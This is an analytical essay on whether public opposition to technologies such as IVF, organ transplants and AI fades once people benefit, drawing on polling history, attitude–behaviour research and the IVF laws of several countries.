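# Does public opposition to a risky technology last once people benefit from it?

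## The claim that opposition fades, and how to test it

New technologies often draw disapproval before many people use them. Vaccination, heart transplants, in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body), genetically modified food, nuclear power and artificial intelligence (AI) all met moral, religious or safety objections early on. Most people now take some of these for granted, while others still divide the public decades later. This matters for law because governments rely partly on surveys to learn whether citizens want restraint, meaning a rule that slows, limits or bans a technology's development or use. A government that acts on such a survey may be responding to a settled judgement or to opposition that will fade once people have used the technology.

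The claim is that stated opposition fades once adoption brings personal benefits, so early polls should carry little weight. Stated opposition is disapproval that someone expresses in a survey, as distinct from refusing to use a technology or voting against it. Adoption is use of the technology, which researchers measure through self-reports, sales or usage records. A personal benefit is a gain to the user or to someone close to them.

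### Who makes the claim

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes the claim in his column *From Yuck to Yippee*. He wrote it after Robert Edwards, an IVF pioneer, won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Bailey describes a "yuck-to-yippee arc" in public reactions to technology, from "initial fear and loathing" to "a warm embrace". His main example is IVF, for which he cites a 1969 poll showing public hostility and a 1978 poll showing support. He also cites contraception. From 1873, American law made trafficking in contraceptives punishable by hard labour, yet by the time Bailey wrote, 86 percent of Americans told the pollster Harris that having the pill available was good for society. He predicts that most people will accept the first healthy human clone, and that they will accept the genetic enhancement of children once it is "safe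 and effective".

Bailey had been arguing this for years. *Shock of the New* (Cavanaugh, 2004) introduced an earlier article by Bailey that compared the biotechnology disputes of the day with old alarms over vaccination, heart transplants and IVF. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a similar account of IVF in *The Stupidity of Dignity*. Leon Kass, a bioethicist who later led a presidential council on bioethics, condemned the procedure in the 1970s. Pinker writes that the United States "swiftly left Kass behind" as soon as it became feasible.

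Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applies the idea to AI. In *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, an interview that a16z posted on 7 January 2026, he distinguishes between asking people what they think and watching what they do. When asked about AI, he says, American voters are "all in a total panic", but they are also downloading the apps, finishing reports with ChatGPT and pasting in quarrels with a partner to find out what to reply. He argues that people speak heatedly when asked for their views but behave more calmly. He concludes that what people do is "the part ultimately that wins", and that in twenty years, or five, or one, everybody will be glad to have AI.

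Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what people choose rather than what they say. Andreessen had used the term in a 2023 interview with Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, where he said that people's behaviour plainly shows they love technology. He added that the polls agreed, with trust in big technology companies at around 70 percent, and that the hostility came from elites. By 2026 he was describing voters as frightened and saying that the polls should be discounted. He did not contradict himself, because trust in technology companies and fear of AI are separate questions. Still, a rule for weighing polls shouldn't depend on whether they are favourable, and Andreessen has money at stake, since his firm invests across the AI industry and aims part of its publicity at Washington.

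People who want AI restrained also predict, with dread, that opposition will fade. On internet forums about AI risk, writers remark that the public often opposes a technology while it is unfamiliar and likes it once it is established. Some conclude that there is little time left to pass laws.

In its strongest form, the claim holds even if opponents are sensible and sincere. People give up nothing when they answer a poll, and those who have never used a technology have to imagine both its harms and its benefits. This leads to what researchers call hypothetical bias, the error that arises when people answer questions about a choice they do not yet face. When people actually choose, they have the technology in front of them and must give up money, time or pride. On this view, their choices are better evidence of what they want, opinion will drift towards those choices, and a legislature that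 follows the early polls will pass laws that voters no longer support by the time the laws take effect.

Bailey's evidence only weakly supports his slogan. Much of the "yuck" in the column comes from a pope, an archbishop, a judge and a nineteenth-century postal agent, not from the general public. He cites only one survey from the pill's early years, which the political scientist Andrew Hacker took among 200 Cornell freshmen in 1965. Most of them favoured letting the university clinic prescribe the pill. The column also covers only technologies that succeeded. A fair sample would include technologies that people disliked and that then failed, which rarely get retrospectives.

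### An attitude, an intention, an act and a law

Much of the argument fails to separate attitudes, intentions, behaviour and views on policy, which can differ within one person. In the case of organ donation, a person may think well of it (an attitude), plan to join the donor register this year (an intention), and may or may not sign up (behaviour). They may also support or oppose a law that presumes everyone's consent (a view on policy). A registered donor can consistently think the state should always ask first. A teacher can also consistently distrust chatbots, never intend to use one, use one on a Sunday night to prepare a lesson, and want a law to keep them out of examinations.

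Psychologists took decades to separate these things, beginning with a study by Richard LaPiere that *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) retells. LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling. They visited 250 establishments, and only one refused to serve them. LaPiere then wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. His 1934 report is the standard example of the attitude–behaviour gap, the difference between what people say about a thing and what they do. As in Andreessen's description, people were more hostile in what they said than in how they acted.

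Later studies seemed to show that the lesson applied more widely. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that one predicts the other exactly. In 1937 Corey compared students' attitudes to cheating with an objective measure of their cheating and found a correlation of 0.02. By 1969 Allan Wicker had reviewed 42 studies and found a typical correlation of 0.15. These results would support Andreessen's dismissal of surveys if there had been no later research.

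Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described both attitudes and behaviour by their target, action, context and time. They reviewed the research and found strong relations only where the attitude and the behaviour matched closely in at least target and action. In LaPiere's study the targets differed, because his letter concerned a whole category of people, while the clerk at the desk dealt with two particular travellers and their American companion. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, a paper on questionnaire design, gives a simpler illustration, in which agreement with "I support organ donation" predicts registration much less accurately than agreement with a statement that one intends to register this year.

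The effect can be large. Armitage and Christian cite a 1979 study by Davidson and Jaccard in which women's general attitude to contraception correlated at only 0.08 with their use of the pill, while a more specific attitude measure correlated at 0.57. They also report a pooled analysis of eight studies that deliberately varied how closely the attitude questions matched the behaviour, and the specific questions again did better. The support is narrower than the principle's fame suggests. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, a recent review of the theory that Ajzen later built on this work, notes that individual studies support the principle but lists it among the effects that meta-analyses of the theory have still to test.

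Applied to AI, the principle makes Andreessen's observation much less surprising. A poll question about whether AI will be bad for society has a different target from a worker's decision to open ChatGPT to finish a report. Ajzen and Fishbein would therefore expect a weak relation between poll answers and use, even if every respondent were calm, honest and well informed.

Using a technology is even weaker evidence of what someone thinks the law on it should be. According to *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science*, attitudes towards an object, a person or a policy are unlikely to predict behaviour. For example, a patient's opinion of health care policy will not predict whether they get a flu vaccination. Correlation is symmetrical, so if people's views of AI law are a poor guide to whether they will use a chatbot, their chatbot use is an equally poor guide to those views.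 Economists and political theorists draw a related distinction between consumer choice, what a person picks for themselves given what others do, and citizen choice, the rule they want for everyone.

### How well intentions predict acts

When the question does match the act, survey answers predict behaviour fairly well. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports Sheeran's earlier pooling of ten meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, in which people's intentions correlated at 0.53 with what they later did. McDermott (2016) expresses the same result as a share of variance, with intentions accounting for 28 percent of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared). The two figures leave different impressions, and neither shows how often a forecast based on someone's stated intention is correct.

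A short calculation does. Suppose intention and behaviour both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and correlate at *r*. Split each at its median, so that half the people count as high and half as low. The share of people who fall on the same side both times is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula can be explained geometrically. After rescaling, each person is a point in a round cloud, and the medians for intention and behaviour are straight lines through its centre, crossing at an angle whose cosine is *r*. People who are above the median on one measure and below it on the other fall in two opposite wedges of that angle. At *r* = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the two wedges cover 120 of the 360 degrees, or one third of the cloud. The other two thirds of people behave as their intention would suggest. Of 1,000 people, 500 have above-median intentions,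 and about 333 of those go on to show above-median behaviour while 167 do not. Predictions based on the survey are therefore right for about 667 of the 1,000 people, compared with 500 for a coin toss.

The table applies the formula to the correlations in this literature. The percentages are approximate because many acts, such as taking the pill, are yes-or-no choices that do not split people evenly. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* pools 88 studies of attitudes and later behaviour, and *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* pools studies of what people eat.

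| What predicts what | Correlation | Share on the same side of both medians |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude to contraception and pill use (Armitage and Christian) | 0.08 | 53% |
| Attitudes and behaviour, Wicker's 42 studies (Armitage and Christian) | 0.15 | 55% |
| Attitudes and later behaviour, 88 studies (Kraus) | 0.38 | 62% |
| Intentions and food choices (*The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*) | 0.45 | 65% |
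| Intentions and behaviour, 422 studies (Sheeran and Webb) | 0.53 | 68% |
| Specific attitude and pill use (Armitage and Christian) | 0.57 | 69% |

So a well-matched survey question predicts behavior much better than guessing, but far from perfectly. These correlations also bear on Andreessen's claim less directly than they seem to. They show whether people who state stronger intentions act more than others do, and they would stay the same if everybody used a technology twice as much as they had said they would, but his claim is about total use. The claim that people come round is also about how individuals change over time, and according to *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025), a correlation across a group usually fails to describe how one person's intentions and actions change together.

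The direction of the mismatch between intention and behaviour also matters. Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Sheeran and Webb report that the mismatch comes mainly from "inclined abstainers", who intend to act but do not. In one meta-analysis that Jekauc and colleagues describe, 46 percent of those who intended to exercise did not follow through. The yuck-to-yippee story depends on the opposite mismatch, in which people say they will not do something and then do it. This also happens, but it accounts for less of the gap in this research. The research is largely about health behaviour, though, and exercising takes more effort than opening an app. Among chatbot users, inclined abstainers may therefore be rarer, and people who start using the technology after saying they would not may be more common.

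Some research favours the claim. Kraus found that attitudes predict behaviour better when they rest on direct experience, and Sheeran and Webb conclude that the stability of an intention over time is the best sign that a person will act on it. Opinions about a technology that nobody has used yet are not based on direct experience, and they may not be stable. Bailey and Andreessen are therefore partly right to distrust a single early poll, but there is less reason to distrust a long run of polls that keep giving the same answer.

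Changing what people intend also changes what they do, but by less. Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) and found that the treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36.

### Whether a personal stake changes views on policy

Nothing so far shows that benefiting from a technology changes what people want from the law. Political scientists have studied this question as the effect of self-interest, and most found a smaller effect than they expected. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the American survey research in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991) and concluded that personal stakes usually have little effect on citizens' views of policy. People without health insurance supported national health insurance barely more than insured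 people did. White parents whose children faced busing for school desegregation opposed it barely more than other white adults did. Party, ideology and attitudes toward the groups involved predicted people's views far better.

Taxes and smoking are exceptions. Californian homeowners who stood to save a known sum from the property tax revolt of the late 1970s were noticeably more likely to support it. Donald Green and Ann Elizabeth Gerken, in *Self-Interest and Public Opinion Toward Smoking Restrictions and Cigarette Taxes* (1989), found that smokers opposed both kinds of measure much more than non-smokers did. In each case the stake was large, and people could see at once how the policy would affect them.

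This gives the fading claim a narrower and more plausible form. A man whose life was saved by a transplant has a large and obvious stake in the technology, so he and his family would probably resist a ban on transplants. Saving an hour on a report gives someone a much smaller stake. The smoking result also suggests that users will fight a rule that takes the product away from them, but it doesn't show how they would feel about a rule that binds only the companies that make it. It also cannot show that use changed anyone's mind, because people who dislike smoke tend not to take up smoking.

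### Other reasons why opposition might fall

If opposition to a technology fell after people began to use it, personal benefit would be one of several possible causes. The others would produce different patterns in the data.

The most obvious rival explanation is that opposition fades because the technology is shown to work. Before the first healthy IVF baby was born, a reasonable person could fear that the procedure would produce damaged children, and the birth gave everyone evidence against that fear, whether or not they were fertile. If proof is the cause, opinion should shift quickly after the demonstration, and about as much among people who will never need the technology as among those who might. Bailey partly concedes this when he makes acceptance depend on the technology being "safe and effective". People who drop their objection after learning that the feared harm did not occur are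 responding to evidence, and they could keep objecting, or object more strongly, if the harm did occur.

Familiarity reduces opposition more slowly. A technology stops seeming strange once neighbours use it and newspapers no longer report on it, so opposition should fall gradually as exposure spreads, even among people who have gained nothing from it.

Generational change can alter the national level of opposition to a technology even if nobody changes their mind. For example, suppose 60 percent of an older generation and 30 percent of a younger one oppose a technology, and these shares stay fixed. When the older generation makes up 80 percent of adults, 54 percent of all adults are opposed. Thirty years later, when it makes up 30 percent, opposition has fallen to 39 percent. Only data by year of birth can distinguish this effect from people changing their minds.

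New safeguards change what people are judging. If a legislature licenses clinics, bans the practice people feared most and sets up an inspectorate, then approval of the regulated technology is weak evidence that people would accept the unregulated one they rejected earlier. In that case opposition fell because it had led to the safeguards, so its fall is not a reason to ignore the next round of opposition.

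Finally, the pollster may have changed the question. Bailey's evidence on IVF compares a 1969 question about whether test-tube babies were against God's will with a 1978 question about approval, and a person could answer yes to both.

### Four tests for each case

The same four tests apply to every technology from IVF to chatbots.

1. **Was a majority ever opposed?** The evidence has to be a survey of the general public. Sermons, court rulings and angry headlines do not count, and neither does a poll in which most people had no opinion.
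2. **Did the same question later get a different answer?** Two polls with different wording can produce a swing that never happened, so the comparison needs the same words and a similar sample at both dates.
3. **Did those who gained change more than others?** If opposition falls from 60 to 40 percent among users and from 60 to 42 percent among everyone else, personal benefit can explain about 2 points of the 20. The best evidence follows the same people over time, because those who start using a technology were often friendlier to it already.
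4. **Did the law change?** A technology can win approval because a ban fell away, or because strict rules arrived and people came to trust them. The first outcome supports those who would discount early opposition. In the second, the opposition left a restraint behind that outlasted it.

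## In vitro fertilisation, 1969 to 2026

Robert Edwards, a Cambridge physiologist, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham in north-west England, spent about ten years learning to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory and start a pregnancy by placing an embryo in a woman's uterus. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born on 25 July 1978. According to Bailey and others, the American public went from horror to approval in nine years.

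### Two polls that asked different things

The evidence that IVF horrified the public is a 1969 survey by the pollster Louis Harris, which Robin Marantz Henig describes in *Pandora's Baby*, her 2004 history of IVF. Weber, in a review also titled *Pandora's Baby*, quotes Henig's summary that more than half of American adults believed IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were "against God's will" and would "encourage promiscuity". Weber adds that "the same poll" in 1978 showed 60 percent of adults in favour of making IVF available to anyone who wanted it.

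Gallup polled Americans on 4–7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the first IVF birth. *Gallup Brain* (Kiefer 2003) reports that 60 percent favoured IVF and 28 percent opposed it (27 percent in the figures Gallup printed that year). Asked to imagine that they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one, 53 percent said they would undergo the procedure.

Gallup's interviewers explained what the doctors had done, including that the sperm came from the woman's husband. Each answer they offered included a reason. People could oppose the operation because it was "not natural", or favour it because it would give a husband and wife a child they could not have otherwise. Anyone who opposed IVF because of birth defects, or because of what happens to spare embryos, had to choose an answer that did not match their reason. The interviewers did not ask whether unmarried people should have access.

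In 1969, by contrast, Harris had asked for a moral and religious verdict on three practices, including surrogacy, which always involves a third person in having a child. It is also unclear what people had in mind in 1969. Christianity Today's *Thoughts on Artificial Insemination* (1957) used "test-tube" babies to mean children conceived with donor sperm, and put the number born in the United States at thousands a year.

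Wording alone can change the answers a great deal, as another Harris survey shows. For *Parents* magazine, the firm telephoned 1,501 American women on 4–6 August 1978, the same weekend as Gallup's poll. Fifty-two percent approved of the procedure that had produced Louise Brown, 24 percent disapproved and 24 percent were unsure. Yet 85 percent of the same women, 33 points more than approved, said it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. Some Americans may well have changed their minds between 1969 and 1978, but comparing two such different questions cannot show how many.

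The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* rejects the claim that the public first opposed IVF and later accepted it. It accuses commentators of rewriting history and describes the public reaction in 1978 as "fascination and approval". The Center campaigns for limits on human genetic engineering, so it has an interest in denying that public opposition fades. Its description is right for August 1978, but it doesn't show what people thought before Louise Brown's birth.

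There is little evidence from the years in between. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report for a House subcommittee, covers IVF along with cloning and gene therapy. It says the loudest criticism came from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and "not, as yet, in a concerted fashion" from the general public. It later says the public reacted to each new advance with something bordering on "real fear", but it cites no survey for either statement. Harris's 1969 poll is therefore still the only evidence here of majority disapproval, and its result covers several practices together. None of this shows that most Americans ever opposed IVF for married couples who could not conceive.

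### Approval came with conditions

The women Harris polled in 1978 put strict limits on their approval of IVF. Only 22 percent would have made IVF available to single women who could not conceive, 21 percent to unmarried couples living together, and 11 percent to lesbians or gay men. Three quarters would have allowed it only after every other method had failed. Forty-five percent said doctors should be able to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, while 40 percent said they should not.

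In the week when IVF was front-page news, a majority of American women approved of it, but 63 percent would have prohibited it until further testing showed its effect on birth defects. Only 24 percent wanted it available at once.

Gallup made this kind of mistake in its own write-up when it said that most Americans would approve of a government decision to fund IVF research. Its published questions covered awareness, approval and willingness to use the procedure, not funding. Harris did ask about federal money, and found that half the women opposed spending it on research into test-tube babies, while 42 percent were in favour.

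If people who condemn a technology in surveys would still use it when they needed it, some opponents of IVF should have said so when Gallup asked about their own use. Out of every 1,000 Americans, about 270 opposed IVF, and only 16 of those (6 percent) said they would have the procedure themselves. About 66 of the 1,000 favoured IVF for others but were unwilling to undergo it. Most people were imagining infertility rather than living with it, so hypothetical bias affects both answers, but few opponents saw themselves as future users.

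Support for IVF varied most with education and age. Among people with a college education, 74 percent were in favour and 18 percent opposed. Among those who had not gone beyond grade school, 30 percent were in favour and 51 percent opposed, and this was the only demographic group in Gallup's table with a majority against. Seventy-one percent of people under 30 approved, compared with 47 percent of those aged 50 and over. Religion mattered less than bishops' statements might suggest. Catholics favoured IVF by 56 percent to 32, and people who had been to church in the past week by 51 to 35.

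### Whether women with fertility problems felt differently

Harris asked the women about their own fertility, which allows a rough test of personal benefit. Twenty-eight percent had tried for a year to become pregnant without success, or had heard from a doctor that they would have trouble. Of these, 61 percent put the difficulty down to their own condition rather than their partner's, which makes them about 17 percent of the whole sample. By coincidence, 61 percent of this group also approved of IVF. Since 52 percent of all the women approved, the figure for everyone else must have been about

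$$\frac{52 - 0.17 \times 61}{0.83} \approx 50 \text{ percent}$$

The women most likely to need IVF were about 11 percentage points more likely to favour it than other women were, mostly because fewer of them were unsure. Their disapproval was only slightly lower, at 21 percent compared with about 25 percent.

These women stood to benefit from IVF but had not yet done so, because no American clinic had produced an IVF baby. Harris also interviewed them only once, and they may have differed from the other women in age or education.

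### Doctors, funders and churches

Much of the documented hostility before 1978 came from institutions. According to the biographical article *Robert Edwards*, Sir Charles Harington, director of the National Institute for Medical Research in London, banned work on human IVF there in the early 1960s, while Edwards was on the staff. In February 1970, The Rhodesia Herald's *Couple provoke babies storm* described an international controversy with medical and church leaders on one side and Sylvia Allen and her husband Kenneth on the other. Sylvia had given eggs at Oldham four times in five months.

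A year later Edwards and Steptoe asked Britain's Medical Research Council, then the country's main funder of medical research, for long-term support. The Council refused on ethical grounds and kept to that policy throughout the 1970s, according to *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*. Private money paid for the work that led to Louise Brown's birth. Public opinion did not stop the grant. The historians who went through the archives wrote in a summary for the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility charity, that the Council's procedures and the attitudes of the time help to explain the decision.

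American officials did much the same. From 1975 federal rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to approve any government-funded research on human IVF. The board concluded in 1979 that such research could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions, but the health department never acted on this and let the board lapse. Research still needed the defunct board's approval until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Since 1996 Congress has renewed a ban on federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private clinics, meanwhile, could offer IVF to paying patients.

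The Catholic Church had come out against IVF in the 1950s, according to Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature*, published in the weeks around the birth. A senior Vatican official repeated in 1978 that interference with nature was "not acceptable". Within days, most American Catholics told Gallup they disagreed. Accounts of a general revulsion that later faded tend to combine the views of the bishops, the funding councils and the public, which differed at the time.

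### What a healthy baby proved

Henig attributes the change in opinion to proof that IVF worked. She writes, in a passage Weber quotes, that once the baby arrived, "so pretty and pink", the case was closed for the general public. The people around the birth understood how much depended on the child's health. *A Baby Named Louise* says that doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days, and that the newspaper group with exclusive rights to the story would pay in full only if she had no serious malformation or mental disability. Louise Brown has written that it is hard to tell what would have become of IVF if she had been born disabled.

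Press and television coverage also helped. In *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'*, Dow (2018) collected more than 140 British newspaper articles from that year and found them largely positive, with little discussion of ethical questions. Journalists presented the Browns as a modest, loving, married couple who needed some help to have a child. A television documentary followed six weeks after the birth. In *Looking into the Test Tube*, Dow (2019) reports that its producer set out to persuade viewers that IVF was morally acceptable. Readers and viewers saw a safe result and a sympathetic family, though few of them stood to benefit personally.

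After a healthy baby was born through IVF in 1978, two thirds of American women still wanted more testing before doctors went on, and the political argument in Britain grew. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. In 1990 Parliament passed a law that allowed such research only under licence and only in the first 14 days after fertilisation, and created a regulator to license and inspect clinics. Britons who approve of IVF today approve of a service that operates under those rules.

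### One question repeated for twenty years

Australia has the best evidence of change over time, because pollsters there kept asking the same question. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 national surveys of about 1,000 people each, held between July 1981 and November 2001. Every survey asked whether people approved of "the test-tube baby method or IVF program" for helping married couples who could not have children. Co-author Carl Wood was a pioneer of IVF in Melbourne, but a polling company ran the fieldwork.

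Opposition to IVF was a minority view in the first survey and had shrunk further by 2001. Approval was 77 percent in the first survey, a year after an Australian team produced the world's third IVF pregnancy. It fell by 8 points the following year, when newspapers began to cover the discarding of embryos, and reached 86 percent by 2001. Approval averaged 74.8 percent across the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997, slightly below its starting level, and 85.6 percent across the 2000 and 2001 surveys.

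The paper suggests that press discussion and the spread of IVF, which by then accounted for nearly two in every 100 Australian births, may explain the rise. Users alone cannot explain it, because parents of IVF children were a tiny share of Australian adults, far below the 11 points by which approval grew. The surveys did not record who had used the treatment or had a relative who did. In the United States in 1978, older people were more doubtful about IVF than the young. If the gap was as large in Australia, generational change is at least as plausible an explanation.

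Answers about other uses of the technology moved in several directions, as the table shows. The figures come from Kovacs and colleagues, who no longer had the 1993 disapproval percentages for the last two rows.

| Use of IVF or donor sperm in Australia | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 1982: 45% approved, 30% disapproved | 1993: 65% approved, 30% disapproved |
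| Surrogacy (commercial in the later question) | 1982: 32% approved, 44% disapproved | 1993: 30% approved, 59% disapproved |
| Donor sperm for single women | 1993: 18% approved | 2000: 38% approved, 54% disapproved |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 1993: 7% approved | 2000: 31% approved, 59% disapproved |

Approval of embryo donation rose by 20 points without any fall in disapproval, because the gain came entirely from people who had been undecided. The surrogacy figures are harder to interpret because the 1982 question did not mention payment, and when the 1993 survey asked separately about unpaid surrogacy, 53 percent approved. Still, after twelve years of IVF births most Australians disapproved of paying a surrogate, so familiarity with IVF had not led them to accept everything it made possible.

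### Italy restrains IVF after twenty years of use

Italian clinics had been delivering IVF babies since 1983, with very little regulation, when parliament passed Law 40 in February 2004. The law confined treatment to infertile heterosexual couples. Doctors could create no more than three embryos in a cycle and had to transfer all of them at once, which ruled out freezing spare ones. The law also banned donor eggs, donor sperm and research on embryos. Italy adopted these rules, among the strictest in Europe, two decades after its citizens had begun to benefit from IVF. If opposition fades once people benefit, we would expect restraints to come early and then lose support.

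Opponents of the law collected enough signatures to put four parts of it to a referendum on 12 and 13 June 2005. In Italy, a referendum can repeal a law only if more than half of the electorate votes, and Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the head of the Italian bishops' conference, urged people not to vote. Only about 26 percent did, so the law stood, even though more than three quarters of those who voted chose repeal on each question.

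Those who stayed at home did not necessarily support Law 40. A referendum on employment law two years earlier had drawn about the same turnout, without any such campaign by the bishops. But the result is evidence against the idea that a public will defend a technology it enjoys. Most Italians did not turn out to vote for IVF, which most of them would never need.

Italian couples who needed IVF went to court. In 2009, in cases brought by patients and clinics, Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the rules that limited treatment to three embryos and required all of them to be transferred at once. In 2012 Rosetta Costa and Walter Pavan, who both carried the gene for cystic fibrosis, won at the European Court of Human Rights. Italian law would have let them abort an affected fetus but did not let them screen their embryos. The Constitutional Court ended the ban on donor eggs and sperm in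 2014, and in 2015 it opened embryo screening to fertile couples with serious hereditary diseases.

So personal benefit helped to bring down much of the law, but through the courts rather than by changing public opinion. It gave a small number of people a strong enough reason to spend years in litigation, and judges then applied constitutional rights that did not depend on what most Italians thought. The law still bans research on embryos, and in May 2025 the Constitutional Court upheld the rule that excludes single women from treatment.

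### Alabama and American policy since 2024

On 16 February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor. Several clinics stopped treatment within days because a laboratory accident could now lead to a wrongful-death claim. Patients part-way through a cycle protested at the state capitol. On 6 March Governor Kay Ivey signed an act giving IVF providers immunity from civil and criminal liability for damage to embryos.

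This is the clearest case of IVF users defeating a restriction, and they did so very quickly. The threat was immediate, the people affected were easy to identify, and Republican legislators who opposed abortion did not want to be seen closing fertility clinics. But the couples who brought the original case were also IVF patients. They had sued after someone wandered into a hospital's storage area and dropped their frozen embryos, and they wanted the law to treat the loss as the death of a child. People who had benefited from IVF therefore did not all agree on the rules. The new act shielded the clinics but left in place the court's reading of the law, which treated embryos as children.

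Pollsters then asked Americans about IVF more often than they had in decades. Schaeffer (2024), in *IVF access overwhelmingly seen as a good thing in the US*, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 70 percent called access to IVF a good thing, 8 percent called it a bad thing, and 22 percent were unsure. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), 62 percent favoured protecting access. These results leave little doubt that most Americans accept IVF, but they cannot be combined with the 1978 polls to show a trend.

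Federal law has changed less than one might expect from public opinion. Senate Republicans blocked a bill for a national right to IVF in June 2024 and again that September. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order asking officials for ways to widen access and cut costs. In October he announced a deal with the manufacturer EMD Serono for cheaper fertility drugs. He also announced guidance to help employers offer fertility benefits, but did not require them to do so. California, by contrast, has required large-group health insurance to cover IVF since January 2026.

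Religious opposition has lasted. The Catholic Church still rejects IVF, and the American bishops objected to the October plan because clinics freeze and destroy embryos as part of IVF. In June 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution urging members to weigh the ethics of IVF. Aaron Earls, who writes for a Southern Baptist publisher, notes that the resolution is not binding. He says IVF accounts for around 2 percent of American births.

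Disagreement over the fate of spare embryos extends far beyond churchgoers. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82 percent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10 percent considered it wrong. Only 49 percent accepted destroying frozen embryos created through IVF, and 43 percent did not. When Harris asked women about discarding embryos in 1978, the split was 45 to 40. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Harris asked what doctors should be allowed to do and Gallup asked what is moral. But they don't suggest that 46 years of IVF births have weakened this objection.

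Many of those who object to destroying IVF embryos would not outlaw it. In the AP-NORC poll, a quarter of adults favoured making it illegal, about a third opposed such a law, and 4 in 10 took neither side. PBS's *More than 6 in 10 Americans support protecting access* reports similar support for a ban in both parties, at about 3 in 10 Republicans and a quarter of Democrats. People also answer differently when a question mentions a purpose. In the same month that Gallup asked about destroying embryos, 63 percent of Americans accepted medical research on embryonic stem cells, according to Baptist News Global, although obtaining those cells normally destroys the embryo.

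## Organ transplants in the United States, Britain and Japan

A transplant from a dead donor involves someone who gains nothing from the operation. Bailey gives heart transplants as one example of early alarm that faded. Some doctors, lawyers and commentators were alarmed in 1968, but there is little sign that most of the public was.

### A poll taken weeks after the first heart transplant

On 3 December 1967 Christiaan Barnard, a surgeon in Cape Town, transplanted the heart of Denise Darvall, a young woman fatally injured by a car, into Louis Washkansky. Washkansky lived for 18 days. In January 1968 Gallup asked Americans whether they would be willing to have their heart or other vital organs donated to medical science when they died, and 70 percent said yes.

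The question did not measure approval of heart transplants, and "medical science" might have suggested a dissecting room to some respondents. They could also agree without having to do anything. But offering your own heart is a stronger commitment than approving of someone else's operation, so the answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people were hostile to transplants. State legislatures weren't hostile either. A model law of 1968 let adults donate their organs by signing a card, and every American state had adopted it within about five years.

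Later surveys found even broader support. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, found 90 to 95 percent support for donation in all five of its surveys since 1993, according to its *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices*. In England, *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* reports support of around 80 percent from 2015 to 2022.

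Denmark comes closer to Bailey's story. In *From motivation to acceptability*, Nordfalk, Olejaz and colleagues (2016) report that public support for donation there was very low in the 1990s but among the highest in Europe by the time they wrote. Recipients and their relatives are too few to have changed national opinion by themselves. Denmark was the last country in Europe to recognise brain death in law, so Danes may have come to trust the new rules or grown used to the practice.

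### Why surgeons stopped and why they started again

Surgeons worldwide performed 105 heart transplants in 1968, and most of the patients died within months. The immune system attacks a transplanted heart as foreign tissue, and the drugs of the time suppressed immunity so broadly that patients who escaped rejection often died of infection. Even Barnard did not expect his patients to live five years, according to Science News' *50 years ago, a pessimistic view for heart transplants* (2018).

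The Montreal Heart Institute, one of the busiest heart transplant centres, suspended its programme in January 1969. Other centres followed, and in 1970 surgeons worldwide performed fewer than 20 heart transplants. British surgeons stopped after three transplants. Surgeons and hospitals gave up the operation because their patients were dying, although nobody had banned it and most Americans said they would donate a heart.

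A few teams carried on, most importantly Norman Shumway's at Stanford University. From the early 1970s they could pass a thin instrument down a vein in the neck, snip a sample of heart muscle and look for rejection under a microscope before the heart began to fail. The share of Stanford's patients who survived a year rose from about 22 percent in 1968 to about 65 percent a decade later. In 1983 American regulators approved ciclosporin, a drug that acts mainly on the white blood cells responsible for rejection, and heart transplantation spread quickly. Science News reports that more than half of recipients now live at least ten years.

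Surgeons also needed a legal definition of when a donor is dead. A heart deteriorates within minutes once blood stops flowing, but a ventilator can keep it beating in a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working. A Harvard committee proposed in 1968 that doctors should treat such patients as dead. Kansas passed a version of this proposal into law in 1970, and most other states adopted it through a model law of the early 1980s. Britain's medical royal colleges set out their own tests in 1976 and stated in 1979 that a patient who met them was dead.

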